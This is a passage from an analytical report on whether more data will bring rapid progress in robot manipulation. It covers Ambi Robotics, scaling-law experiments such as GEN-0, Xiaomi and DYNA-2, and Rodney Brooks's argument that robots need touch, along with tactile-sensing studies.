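Ambi Robotics says that AmbiStack reached the market three times faster than its first sorting machine because it could reuse existing skills. Reuse probably helped, but by then the company also had paying customers, experienced staff and years of practice building similar hardware, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the speedup came from the data.

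Satish and colleagues pretrained another version of the model on public image collections instead of Ambi's own, and its distance errors were 23% higher. They conclude that data from the job itself are important for good performance, though they don't say whether the two sets were the same size. If they are right, pretraining on pictures of parcels should also be poor preparation for work in kitchens. Goldberg made a similar point to 80,000 Hours, comparing a learned model to a player who has thrown darts all over a board. The player can hit new points on the board, but the practice doesn't help when the target moves 20 yards to the left.

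Folding shirts is a very different task from sorting parcels. Goldberg seems to accept this, since in the summary of a talk at MIT, *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025), he claims only that Ambi's data close the gap for "a practical subclass of robot skills".

More variety may come from machines that Ambi doesn't build. In February 2026 it began licensing its software for other companies' warehouse robots, which should also send data back to Ambi, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ambi Robotics advances physical AI by licensing its hard-earned robot skills* (2026). Ambi had recorded over 250,000 hours by then and expected to pass 500,000 by the end of the year. The previous 50,000 hours had taken about a year, so the fleet would have to record roughly six times as fast to meet that target.

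### The *Science Robotics* debate

In May 2025 six roboticists debated the motion "Data will solve robotics and automation" at ICRA, a large robotics conference, in Atlanta, with Goldberg moderating. The arguments appeared in *Science Robotics* that August as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), alongside Goldberg's essay. According to *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025), a commentary on the video, the speakers defended assigned sides and then moved towards their own opinions, which were all somewhere in the middle. We can therefore infer little from the line-up about how experts divide, but each side had a strong advocate.

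Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT and Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech argued for the motion. Rus said that physics gives clean models of controlled settings, but that these fail in the messier world outside. Nobody can write equations for folding laundry or for working safely beside a person on an assembly line, so robots have to learn these tasks from experience. Her laboratory records volunteers cooking while sensors track their movements, gaze and fingertip pressure. But she didn't think the methods behind chatbots would carry over directly, and argued that robots need other kinds of learned model that use less data and energy.

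Tedrake offered the most concrete evidence, a two-armed robot with simple grippers that his team trained to core and slice apples of different sizes, shapes and firmness. As the team added demonstrations from more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. If this holds more widely, it weakens the case for engineering, because the ability to recover is what policies trained to copy demonstrations most often lack. But the example is a demonstration, with no published success rate to compare with Ambi's.

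Garg thinks roboticists need to get robots working with data first and explain them later, just as people built steam engines and aeroplanes before they had a thorough theory of either. *The age of empiricism in Physical AI*, an addendum to the debate, develops this argument and adds that a wrong or incomplete model can rule out the best solution in advance. It also concedes that data may be necessary but not sufficient.

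Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University opposed the motion. Kaelbling warned that without models, engineers risk building "systems that work, until they suddenly don't". She described intelligence as a combination of built-in knowledge and data, so the practical question is how much of each to use. Billard argued that another recording is useful only if it contains something new, so collecting ever more is wasteful. She compared this to teaching students, who need good examples rather than more examples.

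Park objected that collecting demonstrations and running huge data centres is expensive and still leaves failures. A robot that handles more than 99 per cent of situations can still do terrible damage in the rest. By the estimate above, Ambi's machines are already in that range, which is good enough for parcels but would not be for a robot holding a blade near someone's face. When an audience member asked about safety, Goldberg brought up a demonstration in which a robot shaved the roboticist Sami Haddadin with a sharp razor, using engineered control and no learning. He jokingly suggested that the other side try it with a learned controller the following year.

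Almost nobody on stage wanted to rely on data alone or engineering alone. Garg himself said a hybrid might be best, citing robots trained on raw data that struggled with unusual cases a physics-based model could have predicted. Tedrake said robotics would probably need both, but that which should be the main approach was still unsettled.

### The case against a single model

Some people who expect gradual progress also doubt that one model will soon control every kind of robot. A veteran of Everyday Robots expresses this doubt in the 2026 essay *Will Robotics Have a ChatGPT Moment?*

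There are good practical reasons to prefer specialists, at least for now. A company can test a parcel robot on the parcels it will handle, without having to show that the same software is safe with kitchen knives. It can set the acceptable failure rate by what a failure costs. PRIME-1 also did best when its training images came from the workplace where it was used.

None of this rules out a general model later. People who favour a single model expect training on many tasks to help, because skills learned for one task should make the next one easier to learn.

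### The bitter lesson

The main objection to relying on engineering comes from the history of AI. In 2019 the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods that can use more computing power have repeatedly overtaken systems built on human expertise. Language researchers once had separate systems for translation and answering questions, and vision researchers had separate ones for detecting objects and tracing their outlines. Large general models now do all of these. If robotics goes the same way, companies that carefully engineer each application may be building systems that a general model will soon make obsolete.

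The data they collect on the way may also be too narrow to produce that general model. The handheld-gripper recordings behind *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* total about half as many hours as Ambi had in January 2025, but they cover more than 1,700 scenarios. Xiaomi didn't have to find a customer for a robot in each scenario before recording it.

Cheaper equipment strengthens the objection. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* is by a roboticist who used to favour systems made of separately designed parts and now expects data to solve robotics eventually. It gives much of the credit to handheld grippers and ALOHA, a low-cost design for teleoperating two robot arms. A mobile version with four arms (two that the operator moves and two that copy them) costs a little over $30,000, about the price of a single research arm a few years earlier.

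The same essay describes SayCan, a Google system from the early 2020s in which a language model chose among a robot's existing skills while conventional software steered the robot to fixed locations. The skills worked only in certain contexts and hardly generalised. The author thinks the system lacked robot data, which neither the language model nor the engineering could supply.

Goldberg accepts Sutton's lesson and writes that learned models will eventually surpass engineered ones and that general-purpose robots will become common. He disagrees about what to do until then. Language and vision researchers could switch to general methods because the internet had already supplied the data. Roboticists have to pay to collect theirs, and a robot that sorts parcels for a fee can fund that collection. A company can then replace the engineered parts one at a time as learned versions become good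 enough. Ambi has already done something like this, replacing specialised vision models with a more general pretrained one that made fewer errors. AI may even take over the writing of conventional control code. Goldberg told Nautilus for *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* that researchers are exploring AI agents that write code as an alternative to VLAs.

This is a good answer to the charge that the engineering is wasted, but it doesn't address how narrow the data is. Ambi was founded in 2018, and its machines now sort parcels, stack boxes, read labels and assemble kits of products, all for logistics companies. That is decent evidence that deployed robots can get better at their jobs and spread to similar ones. No company has yet expanded in this way from warehouses to ordinary homes, where robots would have to deal with cloth, liquids and children. Each step toward the home needs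 a customer willing to pay for a robot that is still learning the job, while a company that pays people to record themselves can start collecting data in kitchens immediately.

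## The view that enough physical data will bring a jump

Goldberg would start with narrow jobs and work up to a general robot. Generalist AI, Physical Intelligence and Skild AI are instead each training one model on as many tasks and places as they can, and plan to adapt it to particular jobs afterwards. General models overtook specialised ones in language and vision once they had enough varied data, and the three companies expect the same with robots.

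### Why these companies want one general model

Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence thinks robots lack intelligence more than hardware. His main evidence, given in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, is that robots could clean an entire house more than a decade ago when a person controlled them remotely. Engineers tried to replace that person with hand-written rules, but the world contains too many different cases for rules to cover. They then trained separate networks for perception, planning and control, which helped, but the fixed hand-offs between the networks kept breaking down. A single network that turns images directly into movements avoids these hand-offs but needs far more data.

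Hausman says π0 showed that a model can learn more or less any task that somebody can collect data for. Getting a robot to work in a home it has never seen is harder, and the only answer he knows of in machine learning is more diverse data. Like Goldberg, he expects most of the data to eventually come from working robots, at a cost that is "basically negative" because customers pay for the work.

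Skild pools data for a similar reason. Its co-founder Abhinav Gupta argues in The Next Web's *The “GPT moment” for robots is already here* (2026) that no single task or type of robot produces enough data to train a good model. Skild therefore trains one model on human video, simulated practice and a small amount of data from real robots. Gupta doesn't expect overnight adoption even if this works, because robots have to be installed one at a time.

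Generalist has supplied most of the numbers for this argument. It says robot models now improve with data as predictably as language models do. If that is right, a company can calculate how much a given number of recordings will improve its robots, and can make them better largely by paying for more recordings.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters or the amount of data or computation used to train it. According to *Physical AI* (2026), researchers found in 2020 that the error of language models falls as a power law in all three, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, ten times the data multiplies the error by the same fraction whether the model started with a thousand recordings or a billion. A laboratory can therefore use small models to predict the error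 of an expensive one before paying to train it.

Robotics had shown signs of this before Generalist's work. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024), a meta-analysis of 327 papers, found that robot performance also followed power laws and improved faster than performance on language tasks. But a meta-analysis has to compare results from many different robots and tests. Training the same model on different amounts of data, as Generalist did, gives better evidence.

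### GEN-0's experiments

Generalist pretrained versions of GEN-0 on different subsets of its 270,000 hours of recordings, then fine-tuned each version on 16 sets of tasks at once, including building with Lego and packing fast food. It compared the versions by next-action error, the difference between the movement a model predicts and the movement in a recording kept out of training. More pretraining data lowered the error on all 16 sets.

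The company also tested the models on real robots in blind comparisons, so that evaluators couldn't favour a model they knew to be bigger. More pretraining again led to more completed tasks. The gains were significant even when the models were fine-tuned on only 5.6 hours of task-specific data, about 1% of what Generalist had. The highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, came from combining the full pretraining set with all 550-plus hours of task-specific data. Different people had collected the pretraining and fine-tuning data in different places, so the larger pretraining sets didn't help simply by containing more recordings of the test set-up.

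This is good evidence that general pretraining helps, but the 99% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Generalist doesn't name the tasks that reached it or give the number of trials. And if one robot recorded the 550 hours at the three hours a day mentioned earlier, it would have needed about six months. A robot that needs anything like that for each new job isn't general-purpose, so the results with 5.6 hours are more relevant to the prospect of a jump.

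Generalist also trained versions of its model with 1, 6 and 7 billion weights and tracked their error on a long task absent from the training data. The smallest stopped improving early, while the larger ones kept improving. Generalist calls the stall "ossification", a term language researchers use when a model can no longer absorb more data. They had seen it in models with around 10 million weights, a hundredth the size of Generalist's smallest. Generalist infers that physical skill needs a much larger network than language does before extra data becomes useful, and it describes the change as a "phase transition".

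Three model sizes, two of them nearly equal, can't show where such a threshold lies or how sharp it is. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does offer some independent support for the general idea. They trained a simulated robot to roll a ball to a target and found almost no regular relation between data and success. When they enlarged the network, the results closely followed a power law. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports no stall in its smallest model, which has 2.6 billion weights, but that experiment used only 20,000 hours of recordings, so the model had much less data to fit.

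### The power law and its exponent

Generalist summarises its results in one formula:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the prediction error on a task after fine-tuning, D is the number of recorded movement sequences used for pretraining, and D_c is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent α determines how quickly the error falls as D increases. The company fitted this curve for a set of clothes-handling tasks, including sorting, buttoning and hanging garments, and used it to predict the error with a billion pretraining sequences.

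The announcement doesn't give a value for α. If α is 0.1, ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79, a cut of about 21%. Halving the error takes 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much data, because (2^10)^−0.1 = 0.5. For GEN-0, that would be about 270 million hours, nearly a third of Goldberg's 100,000 years.

The formula also wrongly implies that enough data would bring the error down to zero. People perform the same task in slightly different ways, and no model can predict exactly which way the next person will choose. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the formula to represent the error that no amount of data removes. The formula may still describe GEN-0's range well, but its forecasts become less trustworthy the further they go beyond that range.

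*RoboJEPA* (2026) tested this kind of forecast. It fitted several curves to models with up to 2 billion weights, then used them to predict the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. A power law with a fixed exponent missed by two to three times as much as a curve whose exponent changed with scale. These were world models, which predict how a scene will change, and the curves related error to computation instead of data. The result is still a reason not to rely on a fixed exponent over a long range, but it doesn't show how to correct Generalist's forecast.

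### Prediction error and finished tasks

Generalist fitted its law to prediction error, so the forecast for a billion sequences doesn't show how many shirts a robot would hang up. Testing a model on recordings doesn't measure how a robot copes with its own mistakes, and a model can get a low squared error by averaging different ways of folding a shirt.

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured both prediction error and robot performance. In one experiment on pouring from a bottle, the two were almost perfectly correlated. Another experiment compared two ways of training the part of the model that processes images. Adjusting only a small set of added weights gave a lower prediction error than adjusting the whole network (0.0049 against 0.006), but the robot performed worse, scoring 0.72 out of 1 against 0.90. Lin and colleagues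 found no pattern in when such anomalies appeared, and used prediction error mainly to catch models with obvious faults.

In Generalist's own comparison of eight training datasets, one mixture of two kinds of data from the same supplier produced some of the highest prediction errors. But it did best or nearly best on another measure, which compares the range of movements a model might make with the recorded movement. The company thinks models with this combination may be better suited to reinforcement learning, so it doesn't judge models by prediction error alone.

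Prediction error can understate progress too. Dyna Robotics trained its DYNA-2 model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of first-person human video. gmagazine reports the fitted law as error = 0.0691 × D^−0.018, where D is the amount of video, so a thousand times more video lowered the error by only 12%. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that over the same range, the combined score on 14 robot tasks, measured after further training on robot data, rose from 20% to 53%.

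### Variety and volume

Lin and colleagues also ran the most careful early study of which data to collect. They used handheld grippers to record people pouring from a bottle and placing a computer mouse on its pad, in up to 32 environments with a different object in each. They trained policies on subsets of these recordings and tested them in eight new environments, shuffling the order so that the testers didn't know which policy they were scoring. The study took more than 15,000 trials on real robots.

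Training in more environments and with more objects helped a great deal. On the mouse task, the score in new environments with new objects rose from 0.13 after training in one environment to 0.92 after training in 32. Adding more demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. With 16 environments and four objects in each, the pouring score rose from 0.48 with 64 demonstrations to 0.78 with 800, but was 0.73 with 6,400.

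The team then tried its method on folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected enough data for both in one afternoon, and the robot succeeded in about 90% of trials in new places. If every household task were this easy, recording a thousand of them would take at most about eight person-years. But the two tasks had only two or three steps each. Each also needed its own policy, so even a thousand such policies would be no use for a task that nobody had recorded.

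Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about general pretraining in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* Several of them work at AgiBot, including Yao Maoqing, whose estimates appeared earlier. They made three pretraining sets of equal size from AgiBot's collection of over a million recordings. The first covered only a tenth of the settings, the second covered the tenth of tasks most relevant to the test, and the third took a tenth of the recordings from every task. After fine-tuning on wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich, the models pretrained on these sets scored 0.33, 0.36 and 0.46 respectively. The model pretrained on the third and most varied set scored highest even though that set contained fewer examples of the skills needed for the test.

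Shi and colleagues found that other kinds of variety helped less or did harm. Operators work at different speeds, which gives a model conflicting examples of how far to move in the next second. Correcting for this raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, as much as collecting 2.5 times the data. Variety in robot bodies wasn't essential. A model pretrained on AgiBot's single type of robot adapted to a different two-armed robot slightly better than one pretrained on Open X-Embodiment's 22 types, scoring 0.43 against 0.38. This weakens Gupta's case for pooling data from every kind of machine. But AgiBot had also collected and checked its data to a common standard, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety in bodies.

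Variety probably matters so much because robot recordings are repetitive. *Physical AI* points out that much of a robot dataset behaves like repeated data, and that the gains from training a language model on the same text shrink rapidly after about four passes. *Mind to Hand* (2025) applied a formula from language research in which each repetition adds less than the one before, and the formula's predictions closely matched the errors of robot models.

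The GEN-0 law may also partly reflect the effect of more varied data. Generalist's recordings come from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, so its larger subsets probably covered more places as well as more hours. A company that recorded ten times as much in the same homes shouldn't expect the same improvement.

### How much data further progress would take

Xiaomi's experiment is closer to what a general-purpose robot would have to do. Its team pretrained a model on different fractions of 20,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings, gave every version the same further training, and tested it on four household tasks in unfamiliar places. The robot succeeded 26% of the time without the gripper data, 53% with an eighth of it, 69% with half and 75% with all of it. From an eighth of the data upwards, the failure rates fit a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. If the trend continued,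 95% success would take about 4 million hours of recordings and 99% about 800 million.

Exponents from several studies are in the table below. Where a study published scores but no exponent, the figure is calculated from the scores.

| Study | What increased | What fell | Exponent | Increase needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, peg with 10 mm clearance | demonstrations of the task, in simulation | failure rate | 0.72 | 2.6 times |
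| Lin and colleagues, mouse task | environments and objects for the task | shortfall from a perfect score | 0.68 | 2.8 times |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | hours of general pretraining | failure rate in unfamiliar places | about 0.30 | about 10 times |
| Xu and colleagues, peg with 4 mm clearance | demonstrations of the task, in simulation | failure rate | 0.19 | 38 times |
| Shi and colleagues | demonstrations for general pretraining | shortfall from a perfect score | 0.08 | about 6,000 times |
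| DYNA-2, 14 robot tasks | hours of human video | shortfall from a perfect score | about 0.08 | about 8,000 times |

The exponents aren't strictly comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty, and each exponent comes from only a few data points. But performance appears to improve much faster with data about the task itself than with general data. This makes sense, because a recording of someone making a sandwich can only help indirectly with folding shorts. By Shi and colleagues' curve, raising the average score from 0.58 to 0.8 would take about 8 billion demonstrations, 8,000 times as many as AgiBot had. That number depends heavily on how they rounded the exponent, but it is large under any plausible rounding.

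General pretraining can improve many tasks at once with the same data, as it did for all 16 of GEN-0's task sets. A company that wants a robot to do one job should probably record that job, but one that wants a robot to do thousands may still find it cheaper to improve them all slowly, particularly if nobody can list the jobs in advance.

Better methods could also change the exponents. *LDA-1B* (2026) reports a 10% gain from low-quality recordings that developers typically throw away because they harm a model trained by imitation. In *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026), one change to how a model learned to predict future images raised its success from 2% to 30% on a difficult simulated test, with no new data. The large increases in the table assume that training methods stay the same, which is unlikely over the years it would take to collect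 that much data.

Precision makes matters worse. Xu and colleagues had a simulated robot insert pegs into holes with different amounts of clearance. With 10 millimetres to spare, halving the failure rate took 2.6 times as many demonstrations. With 4 millimetres, it took 38 times as many. They fitted a second law to these results:

log N = m / (P − c) + n

Here N is the number of demonstrations needed for a chosen success rate, P is the clearance, and m and n are fitted constants. As P approaches the limit c, N grows faster than exponentially. For the standard set-up, c was 2.35 millimetres. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it to 3.85, while more direct demonstrations lowered it to 1.27. These results are from simulation, but they suggest that some failures are much easier to fix with a camera or better demonstrations than with more data.

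### Whether the curves show a jump

A power law is smooth, so it doesn't predict a jump by itself. Steady improvement in each movement could still produce a jump in finished tasks, as in the earlier example of a shirt that takes ten moves to fold. Suppose the robot fails at 10% of its moves, so it finishes 35% of its shirts. Suppose also that its failure rate per move falls as a power law with more data. A thousand times more data would then raise the share of finished shirts to 60% if the exponent is 0.1, or to 88% if it is 0.3. Customers might well experience the second case as a leap if a company could collect the data within a couple of years.

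DYNA-2 showed the closest thing to a sudden rise. On a task that involves turning a key in a lockbox, it scored zero with up to 100,000 hours of video and 90% with a million hours. This resembles the emergent abilities of language models, but it was one task out of 14. A key either turns or it doesn't, so the score could have hidden gradual progress at reaching the lock and lining up the key. Across all 14 tasks, the three tenfold increases in video added 8, 17 and 8 percentage points, so progress wasn't speeding up at the end. Dyna Robotics (2026) itself advertises smooth and predictable improvement.

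A robot can also improve steadily and still be far from useful. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu et al., 2026) reports that success on 25 real-robot tasks rose as pretraining data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours of teleoperation, with no sign of levelling off. But on the full benchmark of 100 tabletop tasks, the paper's best model succeeded only 17% of the time, even after fine-tuning on 130 demonstrations of each task. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 reached 13% on the same test. With partial credit, the best model scored 35%, so it often completed some of the steps but not the whole task.

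None of these studies measures what would happen if robots kept learning at work, which is how Hausman hopes to get most of his data. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that existing scaling laws mostly describe training before deployment or extra computation during a single attempt. A robot that practises and gets corrections might improve faster than those laws predict.

### Is robotics "no longer limited by data"?

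Generalist put this claim in a heading of its GEN-0 announcement, above the figures for the size and growth of its dataset. If the claim means that a well-funded company can now buy physical data in large amounts, the growth of the datasets described earlier supports it. It may also be true of small models, since GEN-0's 1-billion-weight version had more data than it could use.

The claim is wrong as a statement about the field, and Generalist's own results are some of the best evidence against it. The error of its larger models was still falling as the company added data, so data were still limiting them. Generalist also said its systems could process 6.85 years of recordings per day of training. At that rate, a model could process the whole collection in under five days and a week's new recordings in about four hours. Training may take many passes, and Radical Ventures says GEN-1.5 was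 still improving after eight months of training. Even so, people were producing new recordings much more slowly than the computers could process them.

Other developers still describe data as the main constraint. Xiaomi's team reached that conclusion in July 2026, after finding that prediction error depended more on the amount of data than on the size of the model. A month later, Gupta told The Next Web that "we just don't have enough data". Generalist nearly doubled its dataset for GEN-1 but, according to The Robot Report, said the new model couldn't solve every task and that some tasks would need success rates above 99% to be useful.

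## The view that hands, touch and safety are the real limits

The scaling results above come from adding more recordings of the kinds developers already make, mostly images and movements. Rodney Brooks thinks these recordings leave out what skilled hands depend on. He co-created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, used to run MIT's AI laboratory and has built humanoids since the 1990s. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that companies cannot make a robot dexterous with video and remote control alone, however many hours they collect. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, so he isn't a neutral judge.

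### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks starts with the successes that humanoid makers hope to repeat. Speech recognition software learns from huge collections of recordings, but engineers usually first cut the raw sound into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands. These techniques come from telephony, where engineers had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Image software uses a network structure inspired by the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, and language models receive text already divided into words and pieces of words.

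In all three cases, people had long been able to record the signal and present it to someone elsewhere, so they knew the recording contained enough information. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back.

People rely heavily on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to pressure, and others to the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Brooks points to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she drops and fumbles matches and takes about four times as long.

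Tesla and Figure were planning to train their humanoids on video of people working. Brooks thinks video and teleoperation both produce the wrong data, because video leaves out touch and teleoperation captures little of it. He also doubts that a policy is the right thing to learn, since people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

The match videos are weaker evidence than they look. One reader, who builds robot hands, commented that the woman had relied on touch all her life and still found a way to manage without it in about 20 seconds. With practice she might have become nearly as fast as before. The reader's own soft robot hands can handle objects for long periods without sensing, because the material gives way around whatever it holds. Another reader noted that language models learned to use language well without any experience of the things words refer to.

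Brooks replied to a similar objection with the example of reaching into a bag, recognising the objects by feel and pulling out the right one, a task that cameras can't help with. He criticises the plan to rely on ordinary cameras alone, and added that he doesn't object to people using other sensors.

### What cameras miss when a robot buttons a shirt

Han, Peng and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* that people who can't feel their fingertips struggle with simple tasks such as buttoning a shirt, even when they can see. To fasten a button, you pinch it, tilt it, push its edge into the hole and catch that edge on the other side. While you push, your fingers cover both the button and the hole, so a camera would show mostly knuckles. But you can feel from the pressure on your fingertip whether the edge has gone in or is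 pushing against the cloth beside the hole.

Grip force is also hard to see. If two fingertips each press on the button with force N, and the coefficient of friction is μ, the grip holds as long as 2μN is greater than the pull of the cloth. Suppose the cloth pulls with 1 newton, roughly the weight of 100 grams, and μ is 0.5. Each fingertip must then press with more than 1 newton. If the button is smoother and μ is 0.25, each must press with more than 2 newtons. The only visible difference between the two cases may be a slight flattening of the fingertips. Slip begins with movements too small for most cameras to catch, but a person feels them and tightens their grip.

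Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, thinks robots need to control force well to work as people do. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) reports his argument that robots are heavier and stiffer than people, so small errors can do damage. For example, if a surface is one millimetre closer than expected, an arm with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre will push on it with 10 newtons, while an arm with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre will push with half a newton.

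Engineers have known for more than 40 years how to make a robot arm yield when it touches something. They program the arm to behave as if a spring connected it to its target. An arm working on a whiteboard, for example, can be soft toward the board and stiff along its surface. But engineers need to know a lot about the robot and the task to choose the right stiffness. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) mostly learn to move from one pose to the next, as Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, acknowledged to Quanta Magazine. She was surprised by how much robots can do this way, but thinks that even an internet-sized amount of such data would probably not be enough.

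Robots often get around the problem by moving slowly. Agrawal compares this to pushing a chair with a car. A slow driver can control where the chair goes without thinking about force. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, doesn't think every useful task needs force control. But he sees no prospect of useful autonomous humanoids that control only their position.

### What robots have done without touch

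The best evidence against Brooks comes from a challenge set by his colleague Benjie Holson. In September 2025, Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* proposed 15 household tasks to push robots beyond what they could then do. Brooks's essay quotes Holson on the limits of the usual training methods, including the lack of touch and of force feedback at the wrists. Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more.

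Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of Holson's tasks within about three months, using robots without force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he had expected two of the tasks, using a key and spreading peanut butter, to require force sensing. Physical Intelligence mounts a camera on the robot's wrist, close enough to show the rubber on its fingers squashing and the knife pressing into the bread. From these changes, the model can infer roughly how hard the robot is pushing.

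Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that most tasks needed under nine hours of new data. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks, according to Understanding AI (2026). Brooks claims that current approaches won't learn such tasks at all, and says he isn't arguing about speed. These results make his claim look too strong. But a robot that fails about half the time isn't dexterous, and the demonstrations don't show whether touch or more practice would fix the failures.

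Holson's hardest laundry task was to turn a dress shirt's sleeve the right way out, hang the shirt up and fasten at least one button. Physical Intelligence didn't attempt it because its robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. The robot could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules. Holson still listed both tasks as unclaimed in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* in January 2026.

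### The teleoperation test

Another reply to Brooks is to put a person in control of the robot. If an operator who sees only what the robot's cameras see, and feels nothing, can still steer its grippers through a task, then the images must contain enough information and the grippers must be able to make the movements. The robot lacks a controller as good as the operator. Russ Tedrake, who argued for data in the *Science Robotics* debate, told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" with a person operating it, and that people who blame the hardware are making excuses.

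Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in October 2024, apparently under remote control. Understanding AI infers that their hardware was good enough for bartending but their software wasn't. It considers manipulation and transferring skills to new objects and places the biggest barriers to useful robots of any shape. A Galbot robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute, and needed about five minutes of training for every new product. A person could presumably steer the same robot remotely to a new box immediately.

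The test is sound for any task the operator completes, but it proves less than Tedrake suggests. The operator knows how hard to squeeze buttons and glasses from decades of handling them. The test therefore shows that a skilled controller can perform a task without touch, but not that a controller can learn the skill without it, as a policy trained only on images and movements must.

The test also can't show whether slowness comes from the robot or its operator. Chris Paxton, in *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, describes a journalist's video in which NEO, a home humanoid from the start-up 1X, takes five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher under remote control. The robot's joints may have been too slow, or the operator may have had a poor view and no sense of touch. The cause of a failed attempt is just as unclear, unless the body is plainly at fault, as with the gripper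 that was too wide for a sleeve.

Behavioural cloning needs successful demonstrations, and teleoperators can't supply them for tasks they can't do remotely. People using gloves or handheld grippers may be able to, since they can feel the object. Reinforcement learning is another option, as Paxton points out, because a robot that practises by itself can use its touch sensors even if no operator felt what they detect.

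### Experiments that add touch

If a lack of touch data limits robots, adding it should help, and several teams tested this in 2026. Han and colleagues, working with the company Robbyant, gathered about 5,000 hours of touch recordings, two thirds from people wearing sensor gloves and the rest from teleoperated robot hands. Some sensors detect changes in a magnetic field or in electrical resistance, and others film a soft fingertip from the inside as it deforms. Because the sensors differ, software maps all their measuring points onto one standard fingertip shape. During pretraining, the software hides 80% of the points, and a network learns to predict an internal description of the whole pattern from the rest.

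The team then trained four existing policies on 26 real-robot tasks, chosen because touch matters in them. Each policy had a version without touch, one with raw sensor readings and one with the pretrained network's output. All three versions learned from the same demonstrations, 200 for most tasks. The table gives average success rates.

| Policy | No touch | Raw touch readings | Pretrained touch network |
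|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 21.6% | 28.7% | 35.6% |
| π0.5 | 48.1% | 54.7% | 69.9% |
| LingBot-VLA | 48.3% | 56.5% | 73.1% |
| T-Rex | 45.4% | 56.6% | 68.6% |

The pretrained network nearly halved LingBot-VLA's failure rate, from 52% to 27%. On Xiaomi's curve from the previous section, the same reduction would take almost ten times as much general pretraining data. The comparison is rough because Xiaomi didn't choose its tasks for touch, but it suggests that adding a new kind of data can help as much as adding much more of the old kind.

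Some of the largest gains came at steps that a camera can't resolve. Closing a zip, for instance, requires detecting whether the slider has engaged. LingBot-VLA closed it in 11% of trials without touch, 16% with raw touch readings and 55% with the pretrained network. But raw readings cut π0.5's success on the same task from 39% to 15%, and they lowered success in 22 of the 104 combinations of task and policy.

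*TacInno* (2026) offers one reason why touch often helps so little. A soft fingertip flattens whenever a gripper closes, so a policy can predict much of the touch signal from the images and its own movements. The paper's method trains the policy to predict only the rest of the signal. The policy succeeded 70.5% of the time on four real tasks, 9 percentage points more than the best earlier model that used touch.

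*VT-WAM* (2026) also found that adding touch only as an input isn't enough. On one group of tasks, a model that used touch this way succeeded 33% of the time, slightly less often than π0.5 did with cameras alone. A model that learned to predict how the contact would develop succeeded 82% of the time. Part of that gain probably came from prediction in general, since a model that predicted only images reached 57%.

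These results support Brooks's claim, which he drew from the history of speech recognition, that raw touch data are of limited use until somebody finds a good way to process them. They give less support to his pessimism, because researchers had several promising methods within 14 months of his essay, and found them using the same kind of large-scale learning that he doubts will be enough.

Touch data can help a robot that has no sense of touch. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Spark-0*, recorded 1,000 hours of people working in gloves with 460 pressure-sensing points per hand. Software used these recordings to mark where the hands were touching something in each head-camera image, and a model learned to predict the marks. The model then controlled a simulated humanoid without touch sensors and succeeded 71.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a model trained on the same images without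 the touch data. This fits the idea that teleoperators succeed partly because of what they once learned by touch.

The real-robot result in the same study is less convincing. Success rose from 44% to 52%, but each model had only 50 trials, so the difference is four successes and could easily be chance. A version with 100 hours of touch data scored 40%. No model filled all three slots in a test-tube rack.

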